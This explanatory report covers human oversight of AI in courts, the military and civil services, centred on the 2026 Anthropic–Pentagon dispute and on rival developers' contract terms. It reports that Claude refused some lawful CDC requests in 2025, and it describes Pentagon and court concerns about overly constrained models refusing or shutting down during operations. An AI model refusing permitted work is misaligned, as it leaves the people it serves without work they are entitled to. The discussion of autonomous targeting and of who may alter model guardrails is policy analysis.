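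Field studies show that judges use their freedom to override risk scores, often with poor results. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions. Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that this only slightly raised the share of defendants they released, and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode recommendations for lenient bail more often for black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores.

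Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) compared bail judges' overrides with an algorithm's recommendations and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges did no better than chance. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Such comparisons rely partly on estimates because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. If the result holds elsewhere, courts could improve bail decisions by telling each judge how their overrides turned out.

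Staff can also catch faulty scores in practice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made a child welfare tool show some wrong risk scores to the people screening calls about possible neglect or abuse. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the screeners were more likely to override the tool when its score was wrong, though they did not know about the fault. They had other information about the families, including what the caller had told them.

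Sentencing decisions are harder to judge by how accurately they predict reoffending. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, where judges received risk scores for some non-violent offenders, and found no detectable fall in imprisonment or reoffending overall. Judges often gave young offenders lighter sentences than their high scores suggested. These overrides were probably mistakes as predictions, because young people reoffend more often. But many judges think youth makes an offender less blameworthy, and they can't work out from a risk score whether that should outweigh the danger. The case for following an accurate score is stronger in bail decisions, which depend more on prediction.

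### Judges who use AI

Judges now also use language models for research and drafting. Under the AI Act, software that helps judges research facts and law, or apply the law to a case, is high-risk, and the Act's preamble states that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, makes them personally responsible for everything issued in their names and advises against relying on AI for legal research or analysis. Interim guidance for US federal courts from July 2025 cautions judges against delegating case decisions to AI. California required any state court that allowed generative AI to adopt a policy on it by December 2025.

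These rules do not stop a judge from signing a draft she has barely checked. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases read the published reasons and pointed out serious errors, including invented quotations. The judges later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that staff had used AI to help prepare the drafts, which were issued without the usual checks.

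## The dispute between Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon over military terms

Courts and legislatures set most of the limits on what officials may do with AI, but the companies that build it can add their own by writing them into contracts or training models to refuse certain tasks. In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to remove such limits from military contracts, and Anthropic refused to give up two of them.

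American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for military use allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

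### From "any lawful use" to the blacklist

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a wider deployment of Claude, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every department contract for AI services. These terms let the military use a model for any lawful purpose, regardless of the limits the developer would have preferred.

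Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By the company's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

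On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade companies that did business with the military to do business with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still part of the Maven targeting system. That same day, OpenAI published an account of the agreement it had reached with the Pentagon on 27 February.

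Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, noted that the letter was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It covered the use of Claude in military contracts and left contractors free to use it in their other work. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had justified the designation, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued, filing in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws.

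### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic refused for now to let Claude run fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defined as weapons that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He argued that today's leading models are not reliable enough and that the guardrails such weapons would need "don't exist today". Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons as such. Amodei called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy", and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He also offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but says it did not accept.

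This is mainly the reliability argument, so Amodei's stated reasons would no longer apply if engineers built the guardrails and a later model made fewer mistakes than soldiers did. People who object on grounds of dignity would still object. Amodei also wrote that such weapons cannot be relied on to show the critical judgement of professional troops, which could refer to their refusal of unlawful orders as well as their skill. In a January essay he had called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism", which is closer to the argument about restraining power, but his statement of 26 February does not depend on that argument.

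The arithmetic of human review supports the reliability argument if the model is wrong often enough, but Amodei's public statement does not specify an error rate, how reliable a model would have to be, or who would decide when it was reliable enough. He told Michael in an email that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", which the company presumably knows better than the Pentagon does. The argument also applies only to models like Claude. A small program trained to recognise one type of radar might be reliable enough for a weapon long before a general language model is.

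The limit on surveillance rests on a different argument. Amodei wrote that current law allows the government to buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, across the whole population. A more accurate model would make the problem worse, so Anthropic could keep this objection indefinitely even if it one day dropped its objection to autonomous weapons.

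It is also unclear exactly which weapons the limit covers. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a weapon that picks its own targets counts as autonomous even if an officer watches and can stop it. Amodei's definition seems not to cover such a weapon, because it doesn't obviously take people "out of the loop entirely". The contract phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" might cover it. Under either wording, Claude could still propose targets for people to approve, as it reportedly did in Iran.

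### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon denied that it wanted to do the things Anthropic feared. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Its objection was to a company deciding the matter. Without the insults that Trump and Hegseth added, the argument runs:

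1. In a democracy, people whom voters can remove should decide how the armed forces fight.
2. Elected officials have set limits on the use of force, through law and through the policies of the departments they run.
3. A supplier that adds limits of its own forbids things that those officials have chosen to allow.
4. Therefore a supplier should accept every lawful use or let the military buy elsewhere.

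Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He distinguished ruling out a broad category of use in advance from interfering in operations. Many suppliers rule out uses in advance by selling a product for some purposes and not others.

Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. An officer whose base is under attack can't wait for an executive to answer the phone, and an executive who did answer would be making a decision about a military operation. Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic wanted a "veto" therefore has some basis here, even though Anthropic may have meant the offer as a concession and a fixed limit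 that nobody can waive would be stricter.

The second premise is the weakest. Directive 3000.09 is the department's own policy, and the secretary can change it without asking Congress. Where Congress has not legislated, "lawful" partly means whatever the Pentagon currently permits itself. Amodei made the same point about surveillance, where he thinks the law has not caught up with AI. The Pentagon's argument would be much stronger if Congress had settled these questions, and the Senate committee's draft defence bill suggests that some legislators would like to.

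The Pentagon's other argument, set out in Michael's memo, was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". His main evidence of intent was a conversation in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the operation was apparently the one on 3 January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

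The memo conflates two risks. The first is that Anthropic could interfere with Claude remotely. Anthropic gave the California court evidence that once the military has a copy of Claude, the company can't alter it, shut it down or see what anyone types into it. The government offered nothing to rebut this. The second risk is that Claude's training could make it refuse requests. This happened in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Even an unintended refusal of a lawful request would put an officer at risk during a battle.

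The Pentagon already tests each version before using it, which can reduce this second risk, but no test covers every request an officer might make. Every developer's model also carries this risk. In court the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

NSPM-11's limits on disabling or altering military systems apply to AI vendors in general, so they deal with the problem more evenly. An army has good reason to want such limits, since troops could die if a supplier turned off their software over an unpaid bill. But the limits may also stop a company from withdrawing a model when the military uses it for something plainly wrong. Under the restraint argument, a supplier's engineers are a useful check on the government, but nobody elected them, and they could withhold a model for bad reasons as well as good ones.

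### Two laws and two rulings

In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's order. In April the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war. The final rulings matched these preliminary ones, partly because of the wording of the two laws.

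| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
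| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |

Judge Lin held that Section 3252 covers covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and not a company's open insistence on contract terms. By then the government had largely dropped the claim about remote access and was relying on a loss of trust. Lin thought the Pentagon's conduct showed that it did not fear sabotage. The Pentagon had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, had kept negotiating after the designation, and was discussing work with the company on a newer model, Mythos. She also found that Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would not be enough.

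Beyond the statutory issues, Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin accepted, however, that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and her ruling does not require it to buy a model whose terms it dislikes.

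The appeals court read the 2018 law's broader words literally. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from doing things government users asked for. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes. The lack of a remote switch did not help Anthropic, because the military will need new versions of Claude and the company shapes each one in training. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority was also moved by what it called the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during an operation. Stanciuc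 (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's conclusion that balancing the competing risks is a job for the president and the secretary.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the context of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law does not cover a contractor that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing restrictions the government dislikes. She added that any company replacing Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

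The majority is right that "any person" is wider than "an adversary". But its reading of "manipulate" is too broad. Every developer shapes its models in training, and most train them to refuse some requests, so nearly every AI supplier would meet the definition. Designation would then depend mostly on whether the secretary thinks it necessary to exclude a supplier, and the court reviewed that judgement very deferentially. It accepted his "clean break" with Anthropic in place of an inquiry into which uses of Claude were risky. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's statements point to different threats.

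The two laws' different wording explains why one designation could fall and the other stand, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the wording doesn't explain why the courts drew opposite legal conclusions about free speech from the same few weeks of events. Lin found that the government had retaliated against a critic, while the appeals court found that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that officials considered essential. Both findings could be partly true, since the refusal and the criticism came together.

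On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the designation under the 2018 law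 stays in force.

Thayer (2026) sides with the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, but grants that national security must not end judicial review and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier staying inside a critical system while keeping control over lawful uses of it. This is a fair objection to Anthropic's terms but a weaker defence of the designation, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

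### OpenAI's red lines and its contract

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no use of the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's limits. OpenAI nevertheless reached a deal within hours of Anthropic's deadline, and said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

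The contract language OpenAI published is weaker than the red lines. It begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes. It then bars using it "to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The red line includes neither the word "independently" nor that condition.

Each addition narrows what the clause forbids. Suppose a commander authorises a swarm of drones to attack lorries on one road until dawn, and a model then picks the lorries. The Pentagon could say that the model is not acting independently, because the commander set its task. The condition narrows the clause more, because the clause forbids nothing unless law or policy "requires human control". There may be few such cases for conventional weapons, since Directive 3000.09 calls for human "judgment", not "control".

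The third red line also depends on existing rules. Under the contract, the system may not take over other high-stakes decisions "that require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same laws and policies. If no rule requires a person to approve a decision, the clause does not add that requirement. An agency that wanted software to suspend people's payments could argue that no law or policy required an official to approve the suspensions.

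OpenAI showed within days that firmer wording was possible. On 2 March it announced an amendment that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying commercial data about them. This more or less directly addresses Amodei's example of purchased records. The words "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" leave some room for argument, but the ban no longer depends on another rule already forbidding the practice. The ban also seems to conflict with the Pentagon's principle that suppliers may not add limits beyond those in law, although the Pentagon could reply that it considers such surveillance illegal anyway. The amendment did not change the weapons clause.

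### Whether a cloud-only model can direct a weapon

OpenAI relies on how its models are deployed as well as on the contract's wording. It provides them only through the cloud, so they run in data centres and not on "edge" devices such as a computer inside a drone. It argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because those would require edge deployment.

This is true of some weapons, such as a ship's gun that has seconds to hit a missile, or a drone that has lost its radio link.

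The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't depend on where the computer is. Drones above a road could send pictures to a data centre, where a model identifies a military lorry and sends back an order to attack. If the link works, a delay of a few seconds hardly matters against a lorry, and ordinary flight software on the drone could handle the final dive. The court record in Anthropic's case describes a similar possible use of Claude, in which the model classifies an object as a military target, determines that it meets the criteria for attack and launches a strike, none of which has to happen on board.

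OpenAI is right that its arrangement is easier to enforce than Anthropic's was. Cloud deployment lets OpenAI run and update its own safety software around the model, including classifiers (programs that look for forbidden uses). Anthropic's limits on military use were only contractual, and it could not see what the military did with Claude.

Even so, a classifier can check only what passes through the model. If the Pentagon sends a picture and asks whether the vehicle is military, the request is the same whether an officer reads the answer or a drone acts on it. To tell these uses apart, OpenAI would have to know what the rest of the system does. Its cleared engineers might find out. OpenAI describes them as "in the loop", but that can't mean they approve each action, since no military would run its software that way. OpenAI says it is confident that its models cannot power autonomous weapons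 under the agreement, and it cites its list of safeguards but no results from testing them.

The safety software also gives OpenAI a power that the Pentagon objected to Anthropic having. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's ability to alter guardrails, and OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its own. If a classifier blocked a lawful strike, OpenAI would be enforcing its red line against a military that had bought the right to all lawful uses. NSPM-11's restrictions on vendors and the appeals court's broad reading of "manipulate" might then apply. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke it, but it could not use that ground to object to a use the contract allows.

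### Whether the contract freezes current policy

NSPM-11 has ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09. OpenAI says the revision would not affect its contract, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company meant "applicable law" to be the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published wording of OpenAI's contract does not freeze the law that applies to it. American courts normally judge an act by the law in force when it happens. In 1871 a railway gave an injured couple, the Mottleys, free passes for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court held in 1911 that the railway no longer had to honour them. *United States v. Winstar* (1996) is closer to OpenAI's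 situation. Savings banks had contracts requiring them to follow all applicable statutes and regulations, and the court read this as a duty to follow later rules too.

Parties can include a freezing clause in a contract to fix the applicable law as it stood at signing. Such clauses appear mainly in international investment agreements, and the text OpenAI published has none. Charlie Bullock of LawAI reached the same conclusion about policy. Howard and Versweyveld quote him as saying that the contract requires the Pentagon to follow its own policy, but that the Pentagon "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants".

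OpenAI's best reply is that the contract cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. Howard and Versweyveld treat the sentence containing that date as a mere description of the directive. A court might give the date more weight, since people seldom put a dated rule into a contract for no reason. But the dated sentence only requires the Pentagon to verify and test AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The sentence about human control, which OpenAI's reply needs to cover, refers to "Department policy" without a date.

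Their older cases are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem. A contract can't stop Congress from changing the law, but a department can usually promise to do less than the law allows. The Pentagon did so when it accepted Anthropic's limits in earlier terms. OpenAI could have asked for a promise that a person would approve every target, even if the directive later changed. Unpublished parts of the contract may be stricter, though a company defending its deal would probably have published its strongest clauses.

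Whether the contract freezes the 2023 directive may matter less than either side implies, because freezing it would preserve both the safeguards and the permission to field autonomous weapons after senior review.

### One swarm under four texts

Suppose the Pentagon develops a swarm of forty drones to destroy military lorries. A language model in a data centre analyses the pictures they send back, decides which vehicles are military and assigns a drone to each. No operator approves individual targets. The weapon passes its tests, lawyers find it lawful, and the three senior officials approve it in both reviews. A commander then sends the swarm over the road the farmer uses to take his flour to market.

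| Text | Nobody can stop the swarm after launch | An officer watches and can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limit | Forbidden with today's models | Probably allowed by Amodei's definition, but perhaps not by the contract's "lethal autonomous warfare" |
| OpenAI's red line | Forbidden | Forbidden, if "autonomous" has the Pentagon's meaning |
| OpenAI's contract | Allowed unless law or policy requires human control | Allowed on the same condition |
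| "Any lawful use" | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful |

OpenAI's red line is the strictest of the four. It has no exception for better models or for supervision, so it would forbid the swarm even if the software never mistook a flour lorry for a military one. Anthropic's limit would end at some point, though the company hasn't said when. Anthropic's is also the only one of the four with a reason the Pentagon could try to answer, by showing that a model had become reliable enough.

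The last two rows give nearly the same result. OpenAI's contract would forbid the swarm only if some law or policy required human control over it, and using it without that control would then already be unlawful or against Pentagon policy. Breaking an internal policy isn't always illegal, so OpenAI's contract may be slightly stricter than "any lawful use". The senior review makes even that difference small, because the officials who approve the swarm also decide whether it satisfies the policy, and they would be unlikely to approve it if they found that it didn't.

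None of the texts stops the Pentagon from having the model propose the lorries as targets to an operator who approves each one. They also don't specify how long she must look or what she must be able to see. If she has three seconds per lorry, Anthropic and OpenAI could both say that the Pentagon has respected their limits, but the farmer would be little safer than if nobody checked the targets.

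The bottom two rows would change if Congress passed the Senate committee's draft with its supervision rules intact, because a swarm that nobody could stop would no longer be lawful. "Any lawful use" terms would then forbid such a swarm as firmly as Anthropic does now, whichever company supplied the model, and no company would have to enforce the ban. OpenAI's red line would remain stricter on supervised swarms than the contract it signed, because those swarms would still be lawful.

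## What other developers and industry leaders say about human oversight

While Anthropic was in court, the Pentagon was signing up other suppliers. On 1 May 2026 it named eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). They included Google, which had once made a well-known promise about weapons.

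### Google's pledge and what replaced it

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, which then covered only drone video. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against the work and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. That June it published principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It kept the right to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. In October 2018 Google pulled out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

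Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons on 4 February 2025. In its new principles, Google committed to "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law, a standard that an AI weapon could meet. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, defended the change by pointing to a global competition over AI that they thought democracies should lead.

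In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", The Next Web reported. In the contract, the parties reportedly agree that nobody should use Gemini to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans "without appropriate human oversight and control". Reuters could not verify the wording, according to The Jerusalem Post.

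This clause goes further in one respect than the terms Anthropic and OpenAI wanted, because it mentions target selection. On a generous reading, it covers software that picks out the farmer's lorry for an officer to approve. But the parties only agree that the system "should not" do these things, and nobody has defined "appropriate". On a literal reading, the clause would even allow mass surveillance of Americans if somebody oversaw it properly. The agreement also gives Google no right "to control or veto" lawful government decisions. Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI kept full discretion over its own.

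Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI both claim the same red lines against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, replied that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He seems right about the reported text. A court might still use that language to interpret the rest of the contract, but it is hard to see what Google could ask a court to stop.

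Tom's Hardware reports that in February, after an internal ethics review, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. So the company still has a process that can reject a particular weapon, at least before it signs a contract.

### xAI, Meta and Microsoft

Elon Musk's company xAI has also given the Pentagon broad classified access, on terms that Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* describes as similar to Google's. In 2018 Musk, DeepMind and Hassabis signed a pledge, organised by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, that "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine". Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, had entered the drone contest that Google left. An operator can still make each decision to kill in a drone swarm, so entering the contest did not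 necessarily break the pledge, but it does show that signing is weak evidence of which military work a company will refuse.

Meta has relied on a licence to restrict the use of Llama, its family of models that anyone can download. Its policy bans "military" and "warfare" uses, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an older Llama model. Meta replied that this broke its policy, but it had no way to take the model back. It learned of the breach because the researchers published papers about the tool.

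In 2019, when Microsoft employees objected to a contract for army headsets, chief executive Satya Nadella said the company would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". The Pentagon has made a similar argument against Anthropic. In a later policy paper, Microsoft wrote that "we must always ensure that AI remains under human control", but did not say which decisions that covers.

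In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in bulk on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but its privacy promises stopped it from looking at what the unit had stored. Its president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that the newspaper had information the company could not get itself. Google might not have been free to do the same. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal from 2021, and the contract forbids them to deny those services to particular government bodies.

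### Palantir, Anduril and Helsing

Companies that make military products are more willing to argue for autonomy. Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system, wrote in The New York Times in 2023 that his industry should not avoid "building sharp tools for fear they may be turned against us". He also wanted to ensure that "the machine remains subordinate to its creator". He leaves governments to decide what that requires. In 2019 he published a Washington Post article headlined *I'm a tech CEO, and I don't think tech CEOs should be making policy*.

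Karp's modesty about policy is reasonable, but Palantir can't leave the whole decision to its customers, because its engineers help determine what an officer sees before she approves a strike.

Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, argues against the idea that a robot must never decide who dies. In remarks TechCrunch reported in October 2024, he asked "where's the moral high ground" in a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from a Russian tank. This is a strong argument against landmines. But an army considering one of Anduril's drones can usually keep an operator as well, and Luckey's argument does not address whether it should.

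Trae Stephens, Anduril's executive chairman, said he wanted "an accountable, responsible party in the loop" for every decision that could be lethal. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that Stephens meant only that somebody must be accountable, and that a human need not always make the call. On that reading, a commander who sends out a drone at ten in the evening is "in the loop" for a lorry it destroys at four in the morning, even if nobody approved that strike.

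The German company Helsing is similarly loose in describing human oversight of its HX-2 strike drone. It says an operator stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions, without distinguishing between the two. It also advertises that the drone can search for and engage targets without a signal or a continuous data link. An operator with no link cannot approve or stop a strike, so Helsing's claim can be true in those conditions only if she made the critical decision earlier, when she chose the target or the area.

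### What protest achieved

Google's staff had much less success in 2026 than in 2018. More than 580 of them signed a letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse the classified deal, and Google confirmed the deal a day later. Fortune (2026) noted that the company went ahead despite strong employee opposition. Google had dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins over Project Nimbus.

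Turner describes his own campaign in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Senior managers insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. Turner drafted a framework for deals with the Pentagon, which he says nobody evaluated. By his account, after Google signed a deal, Hassabis maintained that the company's AI principles "haven't changed".

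More people left over the following months. A director resigned in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over existing military contracts rather than speculative fears about AI. She had worked on using AI to save energy in the electricity grid, which she came to call "building the nice face of the devil". *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a BBC report that several others had resigned or were about to. Breese credits Liguori with helping to force Google to back down over gagging former staff, but the military contract did not change.

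One reason for the difference may be what Google was selling. Project Maven needed engineers who were willing to work on it. In 2026 Google sold access to commercial models, with what its spokesperson called "industry-standard practices and terms" in a statement to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*). By then, the people who might have refused to build a targeting tool had already built Gemini. The Pentagon also had alternatives. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing" (eWeek, *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*). To restrain a government as soldiers sometimes can, employees at several companies would have to refuse at the same time.

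### Rules for civil customers

Outside the military, developers put most of their requirements for human oversight in usage policies, which customers must accept. The three policies below are from Anthropic (September 2025), OpenAI (October 2025) and Google (December 2024).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | Law, health, insurance, finance and credit, employment, housing | The same, plus others such as education, policing, migration and essential government services | Law, health, insurance, finance, employment, housing, social welfare |
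| The human's part | A qualified professional reviews the advice or decision before it is final | A human reviews high-stakes decisions; a licensed professional is involved in tailored legal or medical advice | A human supervises automated decisions that seriously harm someone's rights |
| Who must comply | Organisations whose output reaches consumers | Everyone who uses its services | Everyone who uses its generative AI |

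Anthropic sets the strictest requirement for the human reviewer, who must be "a qualified professional in that field". The organisation must also disclose that it uses AI. In medicine or law, a licence gives some indication of who is qualified, but there is usually no licence for choosing tenants or sorting job applications. A letting agent could therefore probably appoint almost anyone on its staff.

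The same rule has the narrowest reach. It does not apply when one business supplies another. Suppose a company uses Claude to produce credit scores and sells them to banks, as SCHUFA sells its own. The company could argue that its output never reaches a consumer, and the bank that refuses the loan may have no agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's list also doesn't mention welfare benefits, so the claimant whose payments the agency wants to stop might not be covered. Anthropic prohibits some uses altogether instead of requiring review, such as determining eligibility for parole or sentencing.

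OpenAI's policy would cover her, since an income benefit is surely an essential government service. An official would have to review the suspension but would need no particular qualification. Google's policy mentions social welfare but applies only to decisions with a "material detrimental impact on individual rights", so, like California's law on insurers, it leaves approvals to the software. Its weakness is the word "supervision", which could describe the work of an official who could remove names from Friday's list of suspensions but had time to read only a few of them.

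All three companies use automated tools to look for forbidden uses and can suspend a customer's account. This works reasonably well when the request itself breaks the rules, such as a request for help making a bomb. The tools can't detect a missing review in the same way, because the agency's request for a suspension letter looks the same whether or not an official reads the file. Some business customers also arrange for the developer to keep little or no record of what they type.

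A developer could check more than this by asking large customers for records of how long reviewers took and what they rejected, as regulators could ask of insurers, but those customers might well move to a rival that asked for less. For now, a claimant who suspects that nobody read her file is better off relying on data protection law, which lets a regulator demand evidence from the agency. She has no contract with the developer and may never learn whose model the agency used.

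### Stopping an agent

An agent that pays bills, changes records and writes to customers may take hundreds of steps between human decisions. For such agents, developers mainly promise that people will be able to stop them. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own MAI models, with the motto "people matter more than AI". The draft would require the models to accept correction and shutdown, and to treat any violation of the code as a failure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026).

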